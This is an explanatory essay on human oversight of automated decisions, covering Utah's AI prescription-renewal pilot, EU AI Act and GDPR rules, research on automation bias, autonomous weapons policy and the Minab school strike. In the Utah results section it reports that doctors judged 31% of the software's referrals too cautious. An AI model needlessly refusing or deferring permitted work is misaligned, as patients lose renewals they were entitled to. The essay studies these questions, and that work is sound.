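The doctor is equally skilled in every row, but goes from reducing errors to adding them as the AI improves. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the doctor reduces errors only if the share of right answers they wrongly overrule is lower than the share of wrong answers they correct multiplied by (1 − *a*) ÷ *a*. For an AI that is right 98% of the time, the doctor in the table could wrongly overrule at most 0.8% of its right answers, about one in 120, without adding errors overall.

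Regulators should not judge medical AI by a simple count of mistakes, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose an AI approves 1,000 repeat prescriptions, 30 of them dangerous. A doctor who reviews them stops 15 of the dangerous ones but also delays 60 safe ones, so the number of mistakes rises from 30 to 75. If one dangerous prescription does more harm than four delays, the review still does more good than harm.

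A doctor's review helps most when the doctor knows something the software doesn't, because the two then tend to make different mistakes. A family doctor, for example, may know that a patient drinks heavily or has just lost a spouse. A doctor who reads only the AI's summary of a case has no such advantage, and automation bias makes the doctor more likely to simply agree. Requiring this kind of review could add delay and cost without making patients safer.

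Keeping doctors involved is also meant to preserve their skills for when the software fails. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish specialists who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. The specialists found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The drop fits Bainbridge's argument that skills decline without practice, though other changes at the clinics may explain part of it.

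### Utah's prescription trial

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from Doctronic, a medical chatbot company, renew prescriptions. State and federal laws do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements for the pilot, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Unlike IDx, Doctronic therefore did not have to pass a trial with fixed targets first.

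Patients prove their identity online and photograph the label of their medicine. The software checks a national database of prescriptions, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new medicine or change a dose.

The list of about 190 drugs includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, as well as contraceptives. It leaves out injected drugs and controlled substances, such as strong opioids. The state says the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory tests. But the original list includes the blood thinner apixaban and the blood-pressure drug chlorthalidone, and the state has since proposed that patients on either should have recent test results on file.

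Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), doctors withdraw in three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What a doctor reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

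The first stage has a human in the loop. From the second stage on, a doctor can still find a mistake, but the patient may already have taken the pills.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure before it can move on, including how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no passing score for any measure. State officials have said only that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety". The sample is also small. If there were no serious mistakes in 250 patients, the formula Kalra and Paddock used for cars would give 95% confidence only that such mistakes affect fewer than about 1 in 80 patients. Spread across 190 drugs, 250 patients is little more than one per drug. Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine. That would be considerably better, but the agreement does not require it.

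Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI, and says this holds the software to the same legal standard as a doctor. But its terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The insurance is of little use to patients who have signed away the right to claim on it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals.

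### The doctors' objections

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the trial. They complained that they had learned of it only after it began. They also argued that a renewal is a medical decision, because a doctor has to check whether the medicine still works, whether the dose is right and whether anything new makes the medicine dangerous. Without these checks, patients may stay on an unsuitable treatment for months or years.

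The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that medical experts had examined the plan before launch. This answers the worry about the first stage, but the board's objection applies mainly to the later stages.

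The policy memorandum offers a better defence by comparing the software with how renewals work in practice. Busy clinics often approve renewals from a queue, with little review of the individual patient. Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without a doctor's permission, for 30 days or for the quantity last dispensed. About 22% of the state's adults have no regular primary care provider, and people who run out of medicine may stop taking it. The software may well be worse than the careful doctor in the board's letter, but it may be better than a rushed signature or no renewal at all.

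The memorandum also acknowledges a weakness in this comparison. A pharmacist often knows the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them, but Doctronic's software has only a database of past prescriptions and whatever the patient types. Missing information matters most in long-term illness, because a patient's kidneys, for example, may have deteriorated since the last blood test. Officials considered requiring access to full medical records but decided only to encourage it, because a requirement would exclude many of the people the trial is meant to help.

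They were stricter about some drugs and proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, and any worrying answer would send the case to a doctor. These patients would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days. Matching the amount of human involvement to the danger of each drug makes more sense than one rule for all 190, because a mistake with an allergy tablet is rarely serious.

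Relying on what patients type is itself a risk. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave nearly 1,300 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to use a chatbot to work out what was wrong. The chatbots alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in only about a third, partly because they left out important details. Doctronic's software has an easier task, since it asks set questions about a known medicine, but it can also use only the information it is given.

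### Results so far

In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When they did not agree, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The software referred the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals too cautious. Out of every 100 requests, then, about two were recommended renewals that neither doctor approved, and about nine were referrals that doctors considered too cautious.

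The 97% figure is biased upward because a second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first disagreed. A second doctor might also have rejected some of the renewals that the first approved. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. The company had previously advertised 99.2% agreement with clinicians, but that figure came from its own study of treatment plans in 500 urgent-care cases, which is a different task.

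The American College of Physicians rightly objects that agreement with doctors does not by itself show that the software is safe to use alone. If a doctor sees only what the software has collected, both will miss a symptom the patient never mentioned, and the record will show agreement. To detect such mistakes, the state would have to follow what happens to patients afterwards.

Little of that evidence exists yet. In an update about three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found ways to exploit the software, but officials thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

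Seven months in, the trial was still in its first stage, so the software had not yet renewed a prescription without a doctor's approval. In October 2026, Utah nevertheless approved three more trials that could eventually drop human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in one of them, an AI system from Nolla Health will write first prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of review by doctors. A first prescription is harder than a renewal because no doctor has yet made the diagnosis or chosen the drug.

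Utah could still get a clear answer from the renewal trial by copying parts of the earlier ones. As with IDx-DR, it could set a threshold in advance, stating how low the rate of dangerous renewals must be before doctors may stop reviewing each renewal before it is issued. As in Sweden, it could assign patients at random to the software or to an ordinary clinic, then compare how many are hospitalized and how many stop taking their medicine. The doctors' review could end first for the safest drugs and continue for blood thinners until the software had a much longer record than 250 patients can provide.

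## The European Union's duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a permanent duty for every AI system it classes as high-risk, whereas Utah plans to withdraw doctors from prescription renewals in stages. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, rate people's creditworthiness, assess claims for welfare benefits or help judges, as well as some AI in products such as medical devices. Cars and aircraft stay under their own safety laws.

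The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not compare the machine with the person it replaces. It relies on human overseers to deal with many of the remaining mistakes. Those mistakes are harder to count than car crashes, because a family may never find out that software was wrong to refuse it housing support.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act requires the *provider*, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Oversight must aim to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must be stronger where the system is more dangerous or more autonomous. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify what the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it, must do.

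The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
2. remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. ignore, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all;
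5. interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

Suppose a welfare office buys software that scores claims for fraud risk. The provider might have to warn caseworkers that the scores are unreliable for self-employed people, show which facts raised a score, and let them disregard it. If the software suddenly flagged half of all claims, the office would need a way to switch it off.

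A Dutch scandal shows why interpretation matters. The tax authority used software to select childcare benefit claims for checks, and wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. A civil servant reviewed the claims that the software rated as high-risk, but had little to go on except the rating. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the reviewer got no information about why the score was high.

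Article 14 is weaker on automation bias. Overseers must be able to remain aware of it, but research going back decades has found that the bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check the machine. The article also doesn't generally require anyone to approve each decision. A human on the loop, who watches and can intervene, may be enough.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this check if it considers it disproportionate for police, border control, migration or asylum, which are among the uses where a false match can do the most harm.

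### What the deployer must do, and from when

Even a well-designed override button is useless if the person overseeing the system lacks the time or authority to press it. The European Commission's *Article 26* therefore requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk. They must tell people when a high-risk system of a kind listed in the Act helps to make decisions about them.

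The article leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and sets no minimum time per case. A caseworker who has to clear 240 cases in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. An inspector could argue that such a caseworker lacks the "necessary support", but the deployer could reply that no rule sets a minimum time.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most systems, but the technical standards that companies needed were late, so the EU postponed them. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets the new dates:

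| System | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit, benefits and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

The rule in the last row leaves a large gap. A bank that introduces a credit-scoring system in November 2027 might never have to meet Article 14 if it keeps the same design. The rule also discourages improvements, because a significant redesign would bring the system under the Act.

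### Decisions made solely by machine

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law allows it. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

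A company could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "approve" on everything the computer recommends. European data protection authorities said early on that human involvement must be meaningful, not a token gesture. But two companies could also split the work, with one calculating a score and the other formally making the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on that arrangement in December 2023. A German woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, gave the lender a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrets, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case.

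The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the customer would have nobody to question, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it.

The court's test is how people use a score, not who signs the letter. This makes the test much harder to evade, but "draws strongly" has no clear boundary. A score has plainly decided the matter if a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a poor one, but that is far less clear if the bank refuses 60, and applicants cannot see the bank's figures. The court helped them a little in 2025, when it ruled in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet that people are entitled to an understandable explanation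 of the procedure and principles that produced their result.

### Attempts to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the right in Article 22 of the GDPR not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which they are allowed. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would also let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank with capable loan officers would then no longer have to show that it needs software to refuse loans, which would be difficult under a strict reading of the present rule.

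EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in hiring and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality. Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* reports that the EU's data protection authorities also want to keep the prohibition in principle. A draft circulated among the member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on the whole package in October 2026, but the European Parliament is expected to settle its own only in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Article 22 remains unchanged until the member states and Parliament agree on a text.

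Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Companies may now make most significant decisions by machine without relying on one of the three exceptions. They must tell the person about the decision, let them respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

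Suppose software rejects a job applicant because it misreads a gap in her CV. In the EU, the employer has usually broken the law unless a person meaningfully considered the application or an exception applies. Britain has relaxed this ban, so the employer may reject her first, and she then has to object. But British law makes it harder to pretend that a person decided, because it explicitly counts a decision as solely automated whenever there is "no meaningful human involvement".

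### Green's objection

All these laws assume that a person can catch the machine's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies from around the world and finds little evidence for that assumption. It argues that people usually cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it can make matters worse.

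Like Bainbridge, he doubts that people can check a machine that does the job better than they do. People follow bad advice from algorithms and reject good advice. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score. Explaining how the software reached its answer may not help, since in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong answers more.

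The second part of the argument is that officials who believe in oversight that doesn't work feel free to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, despite doubts about its accuracy and fairness, because judges could overrule it. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, it needs to be good enough for that purpose.

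The overseer can also take the blame for a system's errors. In 2020 police in Detroit arrested a Black man, Robert Williams, because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. The suppliers blamed the officers who used it, and the police chief said that "what failed was a horrible investigation". The officers had investigated badly, but the department's leaders had chosen to use the software, which the chief had also said was wrong about 96% of the time when used alone.

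Even the AI Act's two-person check could not make such a system reliable. Of 100 matches, 96 would be wrong. If a reviewer rejects 80% of the wrong matches and keeps all four right ones, about 19 wrong ones remain. A second reviewer who works independently and equally well would reduce them to about four, so about half of the matches that both reviewers confirmed would still be wrong. If the second reviewer rejected only half of the wrong matches because they knew a colleague had already approved them, about ten would remain.

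### What experiments show

The most relevant test comes from the European Commission's own research centre. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) asked 1,400 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between job or loan applicants, with an AI system advising them. Participants whose system discriminated by gender followed its advice as often as those whose system was designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests above fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI.

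The professionals may have taken less care than usual because the applicants were not real. But a more basic cause of the result is probably that someone who reviews one file at a time cannot see that the software refuses women more often than equally qualified men. Each refusal may look reasonable by itself. An agency can find the pattern by having a statistician, rather than the reviewer, compare thousands of decisions.

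Other experiments are less discouraging. In three studies in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave people advice about a fictional decision and information suggesting the advice might be wrong. They told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The 1,509 members of the public in the first two studies did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert, nor did the 1,345 civil servants in the third. Some apparent automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

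In the second study, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suspected had made them more alert to discrimination. This suggests that awareness can help, though it may fade once the scandal leaves the news.

A human reviewer can catch some of a system's mistakes and still miss too many. Fussey and Murray observed six police trials of live facial recognition in London. Officers judged 26 of the software's 42 matches credible, but they could confirm only eight as correct. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were the wrong person.

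In two American cases, people did better than the software would have done alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk score in only some of 1,891 bail cases. The score did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate, but following it automatically would have made them less accurate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault gave child-protection staff wrong risk scores for some families. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though overruling the software sometimes required a supervisor's approval.

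Green acknowledges the Allegheny result but gives it too little weight. The staff had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit. As with doctors, human review is most useful when the reviewer knows something the software does not. The evidence supports Green's claim that a law cannot assume oversight works, but it does not support a general rule that people make algorithms worse.

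### What a person adds besides accuracy

Defenders of these laws can reply that oversight has purposes besides accuracy. A woman who loses her disability benefit may want to explain that her medical file is out of date, hear the reasons for the decision and have someone answer for it. Even if a review rarely changed the outcome, people might reasonably object to a state that never listens to them. Green agrees that some decisions need human judgement because rules cannot cover every person's circumstances.

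This is a good argument for letting people contest decisions, but it does not justify a reviewer who never speaks to them. A clerk who approves a score in two minutes gives the applicant no hearing. Letting software decide and then properly interviewing anyone who objects might show applicants more respect.

Appeals also correct few mistakes by themselves. Suppose software wrongly refuses payments to 500 people, 10% of them appeal, and 80% of those appeals succeed. The agency corrects 40 decisions and leaves 460 people without their money. The people who don't appeal may be those who are ill, speak the language badly or don't know that a computer was involved. The agency could correct many more mistakes if it looked for a shared cause in the 40 successful appeals and reopened every case which that cause affected, as one software repair can fix a whole fleet of cars.

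Another reply is that agencies can test and train their overseers. Airport security already tests screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. A welfare office could similarly plant 100 wrong recommendations among ordinary files. If caseworkers caught 60, the office could be fairly confident that they catch between 50% and 70% of such mistakes. The office would also have to count how often they overruled correct recommendations, because someone who rejected everything would catch all 100 wrong ones.

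Testing reviewers with planted mistakes is better than counting how often they disagree with the software, though some official guidance treats disagreement as a sign of meaningful oversight. If the software is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it in 98 cases out of 100, and one who never reads the files would agree in all 100. Their rates of agreement are almost the same, so it takes planted mistakes to tell them apart.

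Training can reduce automation bias without eliminating it. Green cites experiments in which people used software better when they had to form a preliminary view before seeing its recommendation. This takes longer, so an agency that bought the software to save time may resist it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that ordinary compliance tests do not easily fit Article 14, because an inspector has to assess whether people understand the system and avoid relying on it too much. For example, an inspector can use a checklist to confirm that a system has a stop button, but not to determine whether anyone would press it in time.

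### Proving that oversight works

Green would require an agency to show in writing that an algorithm is suitable for an important decision before using it. Green would ban some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the algorithms became. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how reliable it is and how much the decision needs individual judgement. A reliable algorithm could apply a fixed income limit largely on its own, but the decision to remove a child from a family would stay mainly or entirely with people.

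If the agency wanted people and software to work together, it would have to show by experiment that the combination improves decisions. It could first test members of the public in a laboratory, then the staff who would do the job, and keep monitoring the staff after launch. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the plan. Green's model for this approval is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

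The AI Act will require public bodies to describe their oversight arrangements in an impact assessment before they first use most high-risk systems, but it will not require them to show by experiment that the arrangements work.

Green's proposal could harm people by delaying software that reduces errors, much as Kalra and Groves found for driverless cars. Suppose caseworkers alone wrongly refuse 8% of 100,000 claims a year, and caseworkers with software would wrongly refuse 5%. Each year spent on tests and hearings would leave 3,000 more claims wrongly refused. The agency would also have to justify the new arrangement without having had to justify the old one. A council may be well placed to decide whether a city should have facial recognition, but less able to judge whether an experiment on caseworkers was sound.

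The burden of proof should still fall on the agency, because it can test its staff and the people it refuses cannot. Regulators could keep the delay short by letting agencies test staff and system together, first on closed cases whose correct outcome is known and then on a random share of new ones. They could require public approval only for policing, child protection and other decisions where the public may object to using such a system at all. Article 14 of the AI Act already requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, and the Commission could say in its guidance that a provider or deployer who claims effective oversight must have measured it.

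## Autonomous weapons and human judgement over force

The EU's AI Act does not apply to military systems, so no equivalent of Article 14 applies to the person who approves an air strike. The best-known national policy on the human role is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons that can choose their own targets.

### Directive 3000.09

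Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it, even if a person watches it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. If an operator sends a missile after a particular column of tanks, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends it to destroy any tank of a certain model in a valley, it is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group of targets.

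The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgement hours before the attack, when deciding where to send the weapon, for how long and against what. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop.

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before the forces use them. Among other things, they check that:

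- the weapon keeps to the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise stops or asks for instructions;
- its design accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets;
- testers have tried it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool it;
- operators can understand it and switch it off;
- lawyers have reviewed it.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review. The directive also exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles, where a person may have only seconds to react. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons, and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not bind the CIA or the police.

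The directive never defines "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new edition a missed opportunity to clarify the term. According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the term has been central to the American position at the UN. American diplomats have argued that the right level of human judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. That is reasonable, since a gun that intercepts missiles cannot wait for approval, while a drone hunting one person usually can. But this flexibility also lets an official call almost any arrangement appropriate.

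The directive sets no numerical safety threshold either. It says that failures must fall to "acceptable levels" and tells officials to establish minimum thresholds. It also has no human benchmark, so a weapon could pass without anyone comparing it with the soldiers it replaces.

In 2026, pressure to use autonomous weapons grew while their definition remained in dispute. In June, President Trump ordered the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A month later, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the existing definitions should be updated because nobody agrees on what "autonomous weapons" means. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo of 30 November set deadlines for creating it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal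 Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Meaningful human control and the Red Cross proposal

Many campaigners and governments prefer the phrase *meaningful human control*, which the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Its supporters usually mean that the weapon is predictable, that its user understands the weapon and the place where it will operate, that someone can intervene in time, and that someone is accountable for the result. This is stricter than the American phrase, because a commander can exercise judgement before a launch and then have no control over what follows, but "meaningful" is as open to dispute as "appropriate".

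The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed more specific rules in 2021. These would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand and predict, and any that target human beings. Other autonomous weapons could strike only certain targets, such as military equipment, with limits on how long, how widely and how often they strike. They could operate only where there are no civilians, and a person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off.

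The two approaches would treat some weapons very differently:

| System | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ship's gun that shoots down missiles | No senior review | Allowed within limits |
| New drone that circles for hours and attacks any enemy radar | Two senior reviews | Allowed only with strict limits on time, place and civilians |
| New drone that finds and kills armed people by itself | Two senior reviews | Banned |
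| Software that recommends a building, which an officer approves | No senior review | Not covered |

The ICRC's rules are easier to apply because an inspector can ask what a weapon targets and for how long. But they could also rule out a weapon that kills fewer civilians than human soldiers would.

### Arkin's case for the machine

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that autonomous weapons could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to fire to protect itself, so it can wait until it is more certain of its target. It does not panic or take revenge, and it can combine information from many sensors.

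Arkin also pointed to how people behave in war, citing a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, and only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat all civilians with dignity and respect.

Arkin designed software called an *ethical governor* to check each attack before a robot carries it out:

1. It blocks the attack if it would break any rule drawn from the laws of war or the mission's orders.
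2. It also blocks the attack unless an order positively requires it, so the robot holds its fire by default.
3. It estimates the civilian harm from each available weapon and chooses the least harmful one that would work. If even that would do too much harm for the importance of the target, it blocks the attack.

One of Arkin's test cases came from Afghanistan, where an American drone crew had found a large group of Taliban but held fire because the group was in a cemetery. In a simulation, the governor blocked the attack for the same reason. It could do so only because its map marked the cemetery correctly.

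Under this argument, the machine must do better than human soldiers in the same situation but need not be perfect. This standard resembles the positive risk balance that Germany's ethics commission proposed for cars. Arkin does not think machines have met the standard and has supported a moratorium until they do. Arkin would also limit them at first to narrow tasks alongside soldiers, such as countering snipers.

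As with cars, much depends on which human the machine is compared with. Suppose 1,000 cars approach a checkpoint too fast and ten of them carry bombs. Frightened soldiers fire at 60 cars, of which nine carry bombs and 51 are harmless. An autonomous robot can wait for clearer evidence, so it fires at only 15, the same nine and six harmless ones. But a person operating the robot from a safe distance could wait just as long. Most of the benefit in this example comes from moving the soldier out of danger, which does not require automating the decision to fire. A fair test would compare the autonomous robot with the remotely operated one.

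The number of strikes matters too. If soldiers wrongly hit civilians in one strike out of 500, 5,000 strikes lead to 10 mistakes. Software that halves the error rate but triples the number of strikes leads to 15. A regulator who counted only mistakes per strike would approve a system that killed more civilians, unless the extra strikes shortened the war.

### Objections to Arkin

The laws of war require attackers to tell civilians from fighters and spare the civilians, a rule called *distinction*. Critics such as the roboticist Noel Sharkey doubt that machines can do this when fighters wear ordinary clothes. A man digging beside a road may be burying a bomb or repairing a drain. Even high accuracy is not enough when civilians far outnumber fighters. If a town has 990 civilians and ten fighters, and a machine classifies 99% of each group correctly, about half of the people it labels as fighters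 will be civilians.

Arkin replies that soldiers also make these mistakes and that a robot can hold its fire when it is unsure. This is convincing for a tank in an empty desert, but much less so for a crowded town. Better software may weaken the objection, though enemies will learn how the software identifies targets and imitate civilians more carefully.

The rule of *proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. There is no formula for how many civilian deaths destroying a radio station would justify, and the answer changes with the battle. Destroying a bridge may stop an army, but it achieves nothing once the army has crossed. In Arkin's design, people set the target's importance in advance, and the software only estimates the harm and chooses the weapon. That works for a short attack, but the commander's estimate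 of the target's importance becomes outdated if the weapon circles for hours. The ICRC's limits on time and area would reduce this problem.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who later co-wrote the argument for mandatory automated cars, objected in 2007 that nobody could fairly take the blame if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. The programmers may have warned of its limits, the commander could not predict what it would do, and punishing a machine is pointless. Arkin's answer was to add software that makes an operator explicitly accept responsibility before the mission and records the reasons for each attack. Accepting responsibility helps only if the operator can predict what the weapon will do, because otherwise the operator may take the blame for other people's decisions. Governments could make commanders liable for using a weapon that nobody had properly tested, which would fill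 much of the gap in responsibility without requiring a person to approve each shot.

Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a machine should not have the power of life and death over people. A soldier can recognise a fellow human being and decide to spare them, but a machine only matches a person to a pattern. On this view, killing someone that way violates their dignity and is wrong even if the machine makes fewer mistakes.

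Arkin's argument suggests that a civilian has more reason to care about surviving than about who made the decision. Artillery crews also kill people they never see, but that shows only that war already falls short of this standard. The objection is a stronger case for banning machines that hunt people than for banning machines that destroy missiles or radars. Governments should demand far more than a slightly lower error rate from a machine that targets people, because they would be giving up the chance of mercy and taking on risks that nobody has yet measured.

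### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab during morning lessons. Counts of the dead range from 156, including 120 children (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*), to at least 175 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that a fence separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that the school later had a sports field and brightly painted walls.

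The evidence points strongly to the United States. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which no other country in the war is known to use. But by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings, so the account of how the mistake happened relies on press reports.

According to those reports, the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the school as a military target, and Central Command, which ran the war, used that label. An analyst had noticed the changes at the site by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

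Accounts differ on AI's role in the deadly strike on a school in Iran. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources, suggests targets and helps officers plan strikes. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in March that former officials and others blamed people rather than AI. They said the site had probably been on a target list that analysts compiled over decades, and that reviewers would normally have looked at it again in the day or two before the strike.

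Later reports attributed a larger role to the software. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). American officials said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information, according to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The earlier and later accounts are compatible, because Maven could have passed on a mistake that people had made years before.

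Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. Maven also reportedly used Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. According to Albergotti, Claude quickly scanned and summarised documents, while The Decoder reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account shows whether Claude played any part in choosing the school.

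### What a human decision is worth at high speed

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said during the war that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as quoted in Briefly's *The Pentagon Is Using Palantir AI to Bomb Thousands of Targets*. If that was true at Minab, a human approved the attack on a school there.

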